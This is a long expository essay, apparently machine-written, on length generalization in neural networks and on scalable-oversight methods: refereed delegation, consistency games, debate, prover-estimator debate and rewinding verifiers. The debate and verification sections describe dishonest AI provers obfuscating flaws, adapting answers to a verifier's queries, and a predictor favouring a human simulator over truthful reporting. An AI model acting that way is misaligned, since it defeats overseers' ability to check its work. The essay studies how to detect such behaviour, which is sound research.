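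One apparent counterexample is parity on strings with a limited number of 1s. If the limit is 50, a program can list the acceptable totals (0, 2, 4 and so on). C-RASP can express this list, yet networks still fail at the task. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, attribute the failure to the program's size. The list grows in proportion to the limit k, and they show that the number of training examples needed could grow exponentially with k. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that parity needs that many examples. Networks do learn to test whether a string has more than k 1s, which takes a program whose length grows only with log k. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) found a related limit, that the length of the training inputs may have to grow exponentially with the size of the program.

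A more serious objection is that training may miss a simple solution that exists. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) set a transformer's weights by hand to compute parity, and it got every longer test string right. Networks trained from random weights also fitted the training strings perfectly, but their accuracy on longer strings was only 56.4% with ordinary training and 60.4% with an added penalty for complexity. By the measure used in that penalty, the hand-made solution had a complexity of about 870 bits and the trained one about 2.8 million. This result contradicts the broad assumption that training finds the simplest function a network can express, but not the RASP-L conjecture, which already predicts difficulty with parity.

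*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that large networks with random starting weights would tend to mix many computations together, so a short RASP program probably wouldn't make a task easy to learn.

Training can even move a network away from a correct solution. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update an internal memory, starting from weights that solved their tasks exactly. Training with the usual penalties on large weights made the networks' predictions on test data worse. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) showed that for one simple language, the correct solution isn't the optimum of the usual training objectives.

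A finite sample contains accidental patterns, and a network can improve its training score slightly by fitting them. Abudy and colleagues found that penalizing the number of bits needed to describe the network generally kept it at or near the exact solution, but they had to use an evolutionary search because standard training can't optimize that penalty. They required exactly the right probabilities, which is stricter than requiring the right next symbol, so some departures from the exact solution would not change an answer.

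### When nobody knows the procedure

Which function is simplest also depends on the architecture. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to determine whether 20 bits were all 1s. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a network could have fit the training data without using them. When a 0 appeared among those five in testing, the transformer got every answer right. If simplicity is measured by the degree of the polynomial needed to express a function, the transformer should have ignored those bits. But in RASP-L, searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line, and leaving out five positions would take more. Zhou and colleagues note that the result doesn't hold for simpler networks without attention.

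The transformer was right only because its inductive bias happened to match the task. If the intended rule had been that the first 15 bits must all be 1s, the training data would have been identical, and the transformer would have been wrong whenever the only 0 was among the last five.

To apply the conjecture, someone must write a program for the task and rule out shorter ones that fit the training data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest program is probably intractable, so they can't say in advance how varied the training data must be or how far a network will generalize. They also don't expect perfect accuracy at unlimited lengths. Anyone who has a program for sorting can run it and doesn't need the predictor.

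The century program doesn't obviously meet the conjecture's conditions. The network would have to skip most of the steps, and there may be no short RASP-L program that does so. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) shows that transformers can imitate most step-by-step computations if they write out each successive state, but writing out every state would save no steps.

Nobody has a program to measure for judgements about difficult research. If predicting what a person would conclude is simpler for the network than reporting what is true, a preference for simplicity will favour the human simulator over the direct translator.

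## The case for checking parts of a computation instead of trusting its answer

People who hold the third view treat every answer as untrusted and accept it only if they can check it with much less computation than it would take to work out. They don't need to know what a network has learned. Amit and colleagues, for example, train models to give a proof along with each answer. The verifier should reject a wrong answer whatever produced it, so Bob could judge the answer 42 by its own proof and ignore the model's average score.

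Many answers have no short proof. The obvious evidence for the result of a long computation is a record of every step, but reading that record takes about as long as the computation. If the result is wrong, at least one step in the record must also be wrong. Checking any one step is quick, but it is hard to find the wrong one.

### One disputed step in a trillion

Researchers have worked out how customers who rent computing power can check parts of a computation. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client that gives the same job to more than one server. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a client can settle a disagreement between the servers by binary search.

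Suppose two systems, called provers, report different results for a computation of a trillion steps. They start from the same state (everything in the program's memory at a given moment). The overseer asks both for the state after 500 billion steps. If their answers match, the overseer searches the second half, and otherwise the first. Either way, the provers agree on the state at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree on the state at its end, so the overseer can halve it again. Since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion, 40 rounds are enough to reach a single step. At least one prover must have got that step wrong, and the overseer carries it out to find out which.

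A state may fill many gigabytes, so the provers instead send its hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ if the state did. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), a prover also supplies a log of the memory that the disputed step reads and writes, so the referee never needs the whole state. The referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the running time and the memory size. At a billion steps a second, the century program would run for about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, and a dispute about it would take 62 rounds.

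The method requires every step of the computation to have exactly one correct result. Neural networks don't automatically meet this condition. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which makes a small language model take about 60% longer to run. They estimate that the whole scheme takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once. A cryptographic proof needs only one prover, which doesn't have to be trusted, but it takes at least 10,000 times as much.

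At least one prover must also be honest. This is a weaker condition than a majority vote needs, but if both provers give the same wrong result, the verifier has no dispute to search. *Refereed Learning* (2025) relies on this condition even more heavily, because once a single check exposes one prover's false answer, the verifier believes the other for the rest of the protocol.

Both conditions are harder to meet when the provers are predictors. Two networks trained on the same short runs might make the same mistake about the long one. An honest prover must also be right about the intermediate states. A computer that has run the program can look them up, but nobody has run the century program, so the predictor would have to correctly predict the state after 50 years, then after 25 or 75, and eventually at two consecutive steps. A single predictor with a wrong final answer must break the program's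 rules at some step, but if it does so at only one step in a trillion, random checks will almost never find it. The overseer can compare its answers with a rival's to learn where to look.

### A game that needs no true answers

Christiano's alternative to trusting generalization, in the Arbital essay, also uses a rival. One learner, P, assigns probabilities to logical statements. Another learner, A, tries to show that those probabilities contradict one another. A can make four kinds of challenge:

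- For any statements φ and ψ, P(φ) should equal P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
- If φ is a general claim about every x, adding one instance of it shouldn't change its probability. "Every x has this property, and so does 7" should be exactly as probable as "every x has this property".
- Two obviously equivalent statements should have the same probability.
- A statement that somebody has observed to be true should have probability 1.

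Suppose P gives φ a probability of 70%, but gives "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" 30% each. These numbers can't all be right, and A can point this out without knowing whether φ is true. Training then penalizes P according to how far its numbers are from the nearest consistent set, and rewards A by the same amount.

With only the last kind of challenge, the game is ordinary training on known answers. The others extend it to statements nobody can settle directly. A can force P to be right about the result of a computation by going through it one step at a time. Christiano also shows how A could use binary search. Suppose P is confident that a property holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for n it holds for n + 1, but is not confident that it holds for 1,000,000. By halving the range about 20 times, A can find two neighbouring numbers between which P's confidence drops. The drop may be tiny,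 because P's confidence can fall gradually over the million steps, but Christiano thinks a cleverer strategy would limit this problem.

A set of probabilities that passed every possible challenge would be consistent with logic and with the observations. No real learner will achieve this, so A will always find some contradiction, and training will keep correcting whichever ones A raises. Nothing in the game makes A raise contradictions that bear on the question people care about. Christiano calls this the most important deficiency and says that without a solution "the whole thing is useless". He suggests rewarding A for challenges that P's own probabilities link to the main question, or training a third component to score relevance, but finds no principled reason to expect either to work.

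Binary search avoids this problem because every question in it concerns the disputed result. The consistency game has no such dispute to guide its questions. It also lets A object only to logical contradictions, not to estimates that go against the statistical evidence. Christiano considers having people judge such objections, but notes that A would then have an incentive to manipulate those people.

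### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using competition to control the incentives, with a human as judge. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Competition can make some very large arguments manageable. For example, a proof that a chess player can force a win must cover every possible reply, whereas a debate follows only the replies the opponent chooses.

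Irving and colleagues describe this advantage using complexity classes. A judge with limited time who reads one side's argument can settle questions in NP, those whose correct answers have short proofs. If two sides debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which includes everything a computer can work out with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes astronomically long. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel's value, so their evidence was more reliable than most arguments.

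The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest debater can win with little more work than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One version resembles the binary search above. Debater A describes the computation's state halfway through, debater B chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this until a single step is left for the judge to check. In another version, called cross-examination, A writes out every step and B points to one mistake.

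Cross-examination requires the judge to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must read when the computation is a circuit of simple logic gates. For a trillion gates, the judge reads 40 bits from B naming the faulty gate, then three more for that gate's claimed output and two inputs. The debaters do the rest of the work, including writing out a trillion values.

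Steps in these debates can also be human judgements. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. If the other model objects, human raters look only at that study, and the objection fails if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

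The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the review, provided that small errors in the judgements have only a small effect on the conclusion, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the disputed step needs about 20 million ratings even if an error in the judgements changes the final probability by no more than its own size. A machine-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.

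The theorem also applies only to work that people could have checked by reading all of it, and their judgements count as correct by definition. If most people would misjudge the disputed step, the debate will reward that mistake, just as training rewarded the human simulator for copying its labellers' errors.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the binary search, an honest prover can locate the disagreement because it knows every intermediate state, but a debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a large number x is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn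 that x isn't prime, so they know at least one of the ten claims is false. But to find a false one they would have to factor x, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

Their solution lets the honest side express uncertainty. A prover, Alice, breaks the question into sub-claims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will usually pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he will be off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so hiding the flaw gains her very little.

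But Bob can also defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most of them did has ρ = 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100.

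Stability has to be good at every level, because the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, this is about one four-millionth, while the reward in the last round can be as high as 1, so it might be hard to detect in training. Bob's work also rises steeply with the number of sub-claims at each level. The bound includes a factor of eight for every sub-claim, which multiplies to about a billion for ten sub-claims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed the error.

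The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on hers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee. In its protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. The paper also proves that any method that can only query human judgement, without knowing how it works, needs a number of queries that grows as ρ^d to find a flawed sub-claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 10 levels, that is about a million queries.

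These results describe debaters who play well, but training may not produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts. It constructs cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The judge's errors can also multiply the learner's mistakes. For any constant d above 1, a learner can master some problems with d mistakes under a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts on those problems force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

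### Doing without an honest rival

Debate helps only if one of the systems argues for the truth, and people may have no system they trust to do so. Classical interactive proofs need only one prover, which may be dishonest. They turn the rules of a computation into algebra, so that a false result leads to equations that probably fail when the verifier tests them at random points.

Human judgement has no known rules to turn into algebra. A verifier can ask a person a question but can't see how they reached their answer. Computer scientists call such a source of answers an oracle, and say that a proof method relativizes if it works with any oracle. The main classical theorems don't relativize, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no efficient single-prover method can do so for all computations. We can see why with a contract of a million sentences that is acceptable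 only if a lawyer would approve every one. If one sentence is bad, a verifier who shows the lawyer 100 random sentences has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, but an honest rival to the prover could point to it.

Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgements change. If the prover's result is wrong, more than that fraction of its claimed judgements must be false. When ε is 1%, about 300 random checks would find a false judgement 95% of the time. This works only if the prover can't change its claims after learning which ones the verifier will check, which Chen and colleagues ensure with checksums or cryptography. Their most efficient version for robust computations needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε.

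In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier instead saves a copy of the AI model's state and restores it before each question. The model then can't adjust an answer to fit the verifier's other questions, unless it can store notes outside that state. Guan and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method needs no cryptography, because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, which AI is bringing under closer scrutiny.

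Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on majority votes over as many as 67 million classifier outputs. The verifier looked up only about 80 of those outputs, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. But the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count, and they point out that a verifier could have estimated these majorities without a prover by sampling about as many outputs. They picked images on which the vote was robust, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real tasks are robust.

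All these methods assume that the overseer carries out each check correctly, or at least that people's answers are right on average. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human mistakes and finds that extra checks cause more true claims to be rejected. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and a person wrongly rejects a true claim in 2% of checks. About 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones would pass five checks in a row. With ten checks, those figures fall to about 0.1% and 82%.

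Replacing the person with a language model doesn't necessarily help. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used one model to question another about its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the questioning model's verdicts were little better than chance because it lacked the knowledge to judge the steps.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs can be checked without either the rival or the sampling. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program, called the kernel, can check every step. Once the kernel accepts a proof, readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and put its results entirely into Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

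People still have to trust the kernel. They also have to read the statement that was proved because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a formal theorem may not match the informal claim that somebody wanted to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Experts can compare that statement and its definitions with the ordinary version, which is far less work than reading a long proof.

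Lean's website describes Tau Ceti, a library for which people plan the work, AI systems write and review the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them.

If some general fact about the century program determines its output, a proof could establish that output without anyone running the program. But for an arbitrary program, there may be no proof of the output much shorter than the list of the program's steps. The kernel can also check only formal statements, and nobody knows how to formally state a claim such as "these experiments show that the system is safe".

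## Does success on short inputs show that the procedure was learned?

For many questions, there is neither a short proof nor an honest rival to point out a wrong answer, so users have to judge a predictor by its record on questions they can check. A perfect record would be reassuring if a network could achieve it only by learning the procedure. Experimenters have studied this in networks that make almost no mistakes within the training range.

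### Multiplication from familiar pieces

Christiano guessed that multiplication would be one of the easier cases. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested multiplication by further training, or fine-tuning, GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on about 1.8 million products of small numbers. The model got nearly all the held-out products right when they were of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The same happened when the training data also included the written working.

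Some networks start to generalize only long after they have fitted their training data, an effect called grokking. Dziri and colleagues extended training to 420,000 steps to look for this effect, but saw no improvement on larger numbers.

They suggest that the model was joining up pieces of calculations from its training data. To multiply 49 by 7 on paper, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes the 3, and carries the 6 into 7 × 4 + 6 = 34. The step 7 × 9 = 63 also occurs in many other products. The researchers counted how often the pieces behind each test question had occurred in training, and the counts were much higher for the questions the model got right. Larger products need longer chains of pieces, which are less likely to have appeared in training.

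A model can also get parts of an answer right without doing the multiplication. In 4,738 × 2,916 = 13,816,008, the final 8 depends only on 8 × 6, and multiplying 4.7 by 2.9 shows that the answer is near 13.6 million. The models in the study picked up such patterns at both ends of the answer.

Familiar pieces are only correlated with right answers, and a network that followed the procedure but made mistakes on steps it had rarely practised might produce the same correlation. The written working is better evidence. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from training, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed working with at least one mistake. A person who makes a mistake in long multiplication seldom gets the right product, so the model probably got many of these answers some other way. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it remembered them from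 its original training text.

### A solution that training misses

The models in that study are now several generations old, and some newer commercial systems can multiply large numbers, possibly by calling a calculator. But small networks still have trouble learning multiplication from questions and answers alone, and *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the reason. They trained a two-layer transformer on about 80,000 products of two four-digit numbers. It got about 1% right when tested on other products of the same size, and a twelve-layer network did no better.

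They then trained another two-layer network on the same products with the working included. On each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens of the working, until only the question and answer remained. This network got all 1,000 test products right without writing down any steps.

The difficulty lies in the middle of the answer. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be digits of the two factors. Column k of the calculation has the total

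sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k,

and the answer's digit in that column is the last digit of sₖ plus the carry from column k − 1. Because of the carry, the digit depends on every pair with i + j no larger than k. That is one product for the units digit, but ten for the digit in column 3.

The network with ordinary training soon learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the other four. It got about 81% of all digits right, but almost no complete answers. The successful network computed products of digit pairs at earlier positions in the text, stored them there, and fetched the ones it needed for each digit of the answer. When Bai and colleagues gave a network with ordinary training the extra task of predicting the running total in each column, it reached 99% accuracy.

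A network may fail because no setting of its weights would carry out the procedure. More data won't help then, and the engineers need a different design or more steps of computation. A network may also fail because training doesn't find a setting that works, even though one exists. The multiplication result is a clear example of this second failure, since the same small design scored about 1% with one kind of training and 100% with another. The transformer described earlier is another example, since it computed parity correctly only after researchers set its weights by hand.

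Both explanations can apply to the same network at different input lengths. A two-layer transformer can evidently express multiplication for four-digit numbers, but its perfect score came from products of the trained size, so it doesn't establish that the network could express multiplication for forty-digit numbers. Larger models may also escape the trap by themselves. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion weights that reached 95%.

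*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a single line. If the products of digit pairs are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 adjustable values is enough.

Christiano's guess may therefore be right about multiplication itself but too optimistic about learning it from answers. All the remedies also came from people who already knew how to multiply, so they knew which working to show, which running total to ask for, or which layout would bring the relevant digits together. This kind of help isn't available for a procedure that nobody knows.

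### Ten networks with the same score

Even a good setup doesn't guarantee that a particular network will learn the procedure. In the 2024 addition experiments, Zhou and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by writing the units first, labelling matching digits, and choosing a suitable positional encoding. They trained ten networks, which differed only in their starting weights, on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. All ten were perfect within that range, but on 100-digit sums the best got more than 98% right and two got almost none.

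The researchers also combined three sets of starting weights with five random orders of the training data. Changing the order alone could greatly change the result, although some starting weights did well with almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training.

Making the networks larger was not a reliable cure. One with 5 million weights reached 80% on 100-digit sums, better than one with 268 million. A longer training range helped much more:

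| Longest sums in training | Longest sums the network could add |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

Suppose an engineer has the ten networks and no calculator that works beyond 40 digits. If she picks one at random, there is a one in five chance that it will get nearly every 100-digit sum wrong. Testing them on another million sums of up to 40 digits wouldn't help her choose, because all ten would probably get them right.

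She could train on sums of up to 30 digits and keep the longer ones for testing. Someone with the century program could train on runs of up to 20 hours and test on runs of a day. This would identify networks that fail just outside the training range. But a network that trained on 30 digits and could add 45-digit numbers still failed long before 100 digits, so passing a test just outside the range is weak evidence about questions far outside it.

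### Training past the best point

A network that handles long inputs at one stage of training may lose the ability later. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on texts two to four times as long. The tests used RULER, a set of tasks that mainly involve finding and using information in a long text.

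Engineers commonly add weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero during training and usually helps networks generalize. Here it hurt performance on the longer texts. With weight decay, scores on those texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without it, they peaked 55% higher, at 44,000 steps, but fell to almost half that peak by the end of training. The networks continued to fit texts of the length they were trained on. Vasylenko and colleagues describe this as overfitting to length.

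Another common technique, dropout, randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers usually apply it before a step that rescales the values. The rescaling then makes the average signal during training differ from the average when the network is in use and nothing is set to zero. Applying dropout after the rescaling removes this difference.

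The researchers limited some layers of SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights, to nearby tokens and trained it further on texts of about 4,000 tokens. With the relocated dropout, the model found a planted fact every time in texts of up to 256,000 tokens, whereas with weight decay it always failed at 8,000.

On the full set of RULER tasks, the weight-decay version of the model scored 83.5 at the trained length and the dropout version scored 74.1. At twice that length, the weight-decay version scored 1.1 and the dropout version scored 50.6. A tester who could compare them only at the trained length would have picked the version that did far worse on longer inputs.

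It is unclear how far this applies to arithmetic. In Zhou and colleagues' addition experiments, moderate weight decay slightly improved the chance of success on long sums, and accuracy on those sums generally rose during training with their best positional encoding. A dropout rate of 20% greatly reduced accuracy on long sums. Vasylenko and colleagues plausibly attribute this drop to the usual placement of dropout, but their own tests mostly involve language and retrieval. Both studies provide evidence that accuracy on long inputs can change a great deal while accuracy within the training range stays about the same.

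### New maps and longer routes

A network may generalize to one kind of new question but not to another. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained small transformers to find the shortest route between two points on a grid map with some streets blocked. The transformers had to give the whole route as a list of moves north, south, east or west.

The model first trained on random walks over all the maps, from which it learned which points were next to each other. It then trained on shortest routes from only one map. On the other maps, it found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training. This is evidence of a general method, since the training included no shortest routes on those maps. But the success rate fell to 77.4% for routes of 21 to 30 moves and 53.0% for routes of 31 to 40. Output length itself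 was probably not the problem, because the random walks were even longer.

The network has more chances to make a mistake on a long route, so we should expect some decline. To measure how much of the decline this explained, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts, each short enough to fall within the training range, and asked the network for each part separately.

| Length of route | Both parts right | Whole route right, if both parts are | Whole route right, overall |
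|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 30 moves | 84.6% | 81.1% | 77.4% |
| 31 to 40 moves | 79.6% | 58.9% | 53.0% |

The parts became only slightly harder as the routes grew. Most of the decline came from routes whose parts the network could solve. In the longer group, it got 41% of those routes wrong when it had to produce the whole route at once. The network had learned something that worked on unfamiliar maps, but it couldn't reliably keep applying it.

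Adding routes of 32 and 34 moves, which made up about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-move routes to nearly 90%. So the network could express a good method for that length, but the original training had failed to teach it. Adding routes of 22 and 24 moves did little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 moves made performance worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network for each correct route, never did better than the best ordinary training. The remedy that worked requires correct answers to problems slightly longer than the ones of interest, and nobody has such answers when the problems of interest are uncheckable.

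*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when it kept the same families of grid puzzles and changed only the size of the grids. Models trained on small grids scored 40 to 59 percentage points lower on large ones. Of the models trained on large grids, two kinds lost 14 points or less on small ones, and a third gained 11. Success on large problems is thus fairly good evidence about small ones, but a person who can check only small problems has to use success on those to judge how a model will do on large ones.

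### A separate solution for each length

A network can also be right at every length in its training range without having one procedure that works for all of them. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, studied this with state tracking, which means keeping a quantity up to date as new information arrives. Their main task was to add a list of numbers modulo m, where the total wraps around to 0 when it reaches m. With m = 2, this is parity. Across more than 200,000 training runs, they looked for the fewest examples a network needed to learn the task.

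Transformers needed far more examples as m, the number of possible totals, grew. When a transformer had to output the running total after each number in a list of ten, it needed 121 examples when m was 2, about 3,900 when m was 5, and about a million when m was 50. A recurrent network needed about 4,600 when m was 50.

The researchers then asked whether learning one length helped with the others. Let Nₙ be the number of examples needed to learn lists of length n alone, and N_joint the number needed to learn all lengths from 2 to L together. The sharing factor is

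κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint.

If the network uses the same procedure at every length, examples of one length also help it learn the others, and κ is well above 1. A value near 1 suggests that it learns each length separately. For transformers, κ was about 1 or lower. It fell to 0.28 on a five-hour clock when the transformer wrote out the running totals after reading the whole list, which means that one network for all the lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as separate networks for each length needed in total. Transformers still learned most efficiently from this format.

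The transformers did about as well as random guessing on lists twice as long as any in training, even those that had fully learned the task within the training range. The recurrent networks got almost all of the longer lists right when they gave the running total after each number, except on some of the largest clocks. They failed when they had to write all the totals at the end, and in that format their κ was also close to 1. Throughout their main results, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that sharing was high when models succeeded on longer lists and low when they failed.

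These experiments show how a perfect score could mislead. A network that has learned a separate solution for each length from 2 to 30 may pass every test in that range but have no solution for length 31. The experiments used simple tasks and mostly small networks, so they don't show that large language models learn each length separately.

### What would show without the right answers

A person without an answer key could detect some of these failures. The sharing factor is one possible warning sign, because measuring it requires only answers within the training range, though it also requires a great many training runs. Errors can also be visible in written working. For example, someone who can check that 7 × 9 = 63 can find a mistake in a long multiplication without knowing the final product.

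One can also compare the answers of several networks. The wrong digits in Zhou and colleagues' 100-digit sums were spread fairly evenly along the answer, so two networks that make mistakes independently will seldom give the same wrong sum. But networks with the same training may have learned the same shortcut and so make the same mistakes.

Sometimes the answer is obviously wrong. With some positional encodings, the addition networks stopped too early, and the sum of two 100-digit numbers shouldn't have 60 digits. A route that crosses a blocked street is also easy to reject. A legal route that is too long is harder to spot, but a user could detect the error by asking for one route to a point in between and another from there to the destination, and finding that together they take fewer moves.

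Other failures give no such sign. A product with the right length, first digit and last digits looks correct even if the middle is wrong, and it can be tested with little computation only because of a special property of arithmetic, such as the one used in casting out nines. Scores at the trained length don't reveal the loss of accuracy on long texts during training, and may even improve as it happens. Comparing networks also fails to reveal errors if the training data never included the part of the procedure that matters, such as the counter in the century program that acts only after fifty years. All the networks could then agree on the same plausible, wrong result.

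## Does the way positions are encoded decide whether a network handles longer inputs?

To add two numbers, a network must match the digits that have the same place value. When the input is longer than any in training, the network may be unable to determine a token's position reliably. Whether this happens depends largely on the positional encoding.

Most position encodings change the scores that attention uses. For every token, a layer computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The token at position t gives the token at position i the score qₜ · kᵢ, the dot product of the query at t and the key at i. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

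### Positions missing from training

The simplest scheme, a learned absolute encoding, stores a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each position and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. GPT-3 used this scheme. If no training text has more than 16 tokens, the vector for position 17 is never used, so training never adjusts it.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, studied the effect of position encoding in a network with one layer and a single attention operation, or head. The network had to copy the second-to-last token of a random text, and the training texts had 8 to 16 tokens. With learned absolute positions, it was always right within that range. On longer texts it was right about 7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, because the head kept attending to a fixed position inside the trained range. Stretching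 the table of trained position vectors to cover longer texts did not help, and neither did reusing the last trained vector.

The original transformer of 2017 calculated a vector for every position, so none were missing. Position j gets the values sin(ωj) and cos(ωj) for a series of frequencies ω. But high positions still produce combinations of values that the network has never trained on.

### Distances in place of positions

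Other schemes make the score depend on the distance between two tokens. Rotary encoding, the usual choice in current language models, treats the entries of each query and key as pairs, and rotates each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair, the score becomes

qₜ · R((i − t)θ) kᵢ,

where R(α) is a rotation through the angle α and θ is a fixed angle for that pair. The positions themselves have dropped out, leaving only their difference. Two tokens at positions 5 and 7 get the same score as the same two tokens at positions 105 and 107.

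ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

qₜ · kᵢ − m(t − i).

The designer fixes the slope m for each head. In a layer with eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, so some heads attend mostly to nearby tokens while others also attend to tokens further back.

The relative bias in Google's T5 model adds a learned number b that depends on the distance:

qₜ · kᵢ + b(t − i).

T5 has 32 such numbers per head. Each distance from 0 to 15 has its own number. Longer distances share the rest in bands that grow wider, and all distances of 128 or more share the last number. So for a text of any length, T5 uses only numbers adjusted during training, provided that some training texts were long enough to reach the last band.

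In Singh and colleagues' copying task, the right token is always one place back. A network with rotary encoding learned this distance and kept using it, and it was still right 83% of the time on texts of 48 tokens, three times the longest in training. Singh and colleagues trace the loss to softmax, which has to divide a total weight of 1 among more and more tokens. If r is the average weight of a wrong token relative to the right one, the right token's share in a text of L tokens is

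1 / (1 + (L − 1)r).

With r = 0.02, close to the measured value, the share is 77% at 16 tokens, 52% at 48 and 5% at 1,000. So a network can attend to the right place at every length, but in a long input the combined weight of the other tokens can still outweigh the answer.

When the right token was two places back, ALiBi failed almost completely, because its penalty always ranks the nearest token highest. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves a general version of this result for one head that uses only positions. For a relative encoding to work at every length, the head must need to look back the same distance from nearly all positions, and the encoding must be able to give that distance the highest score.

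### No encoding at all

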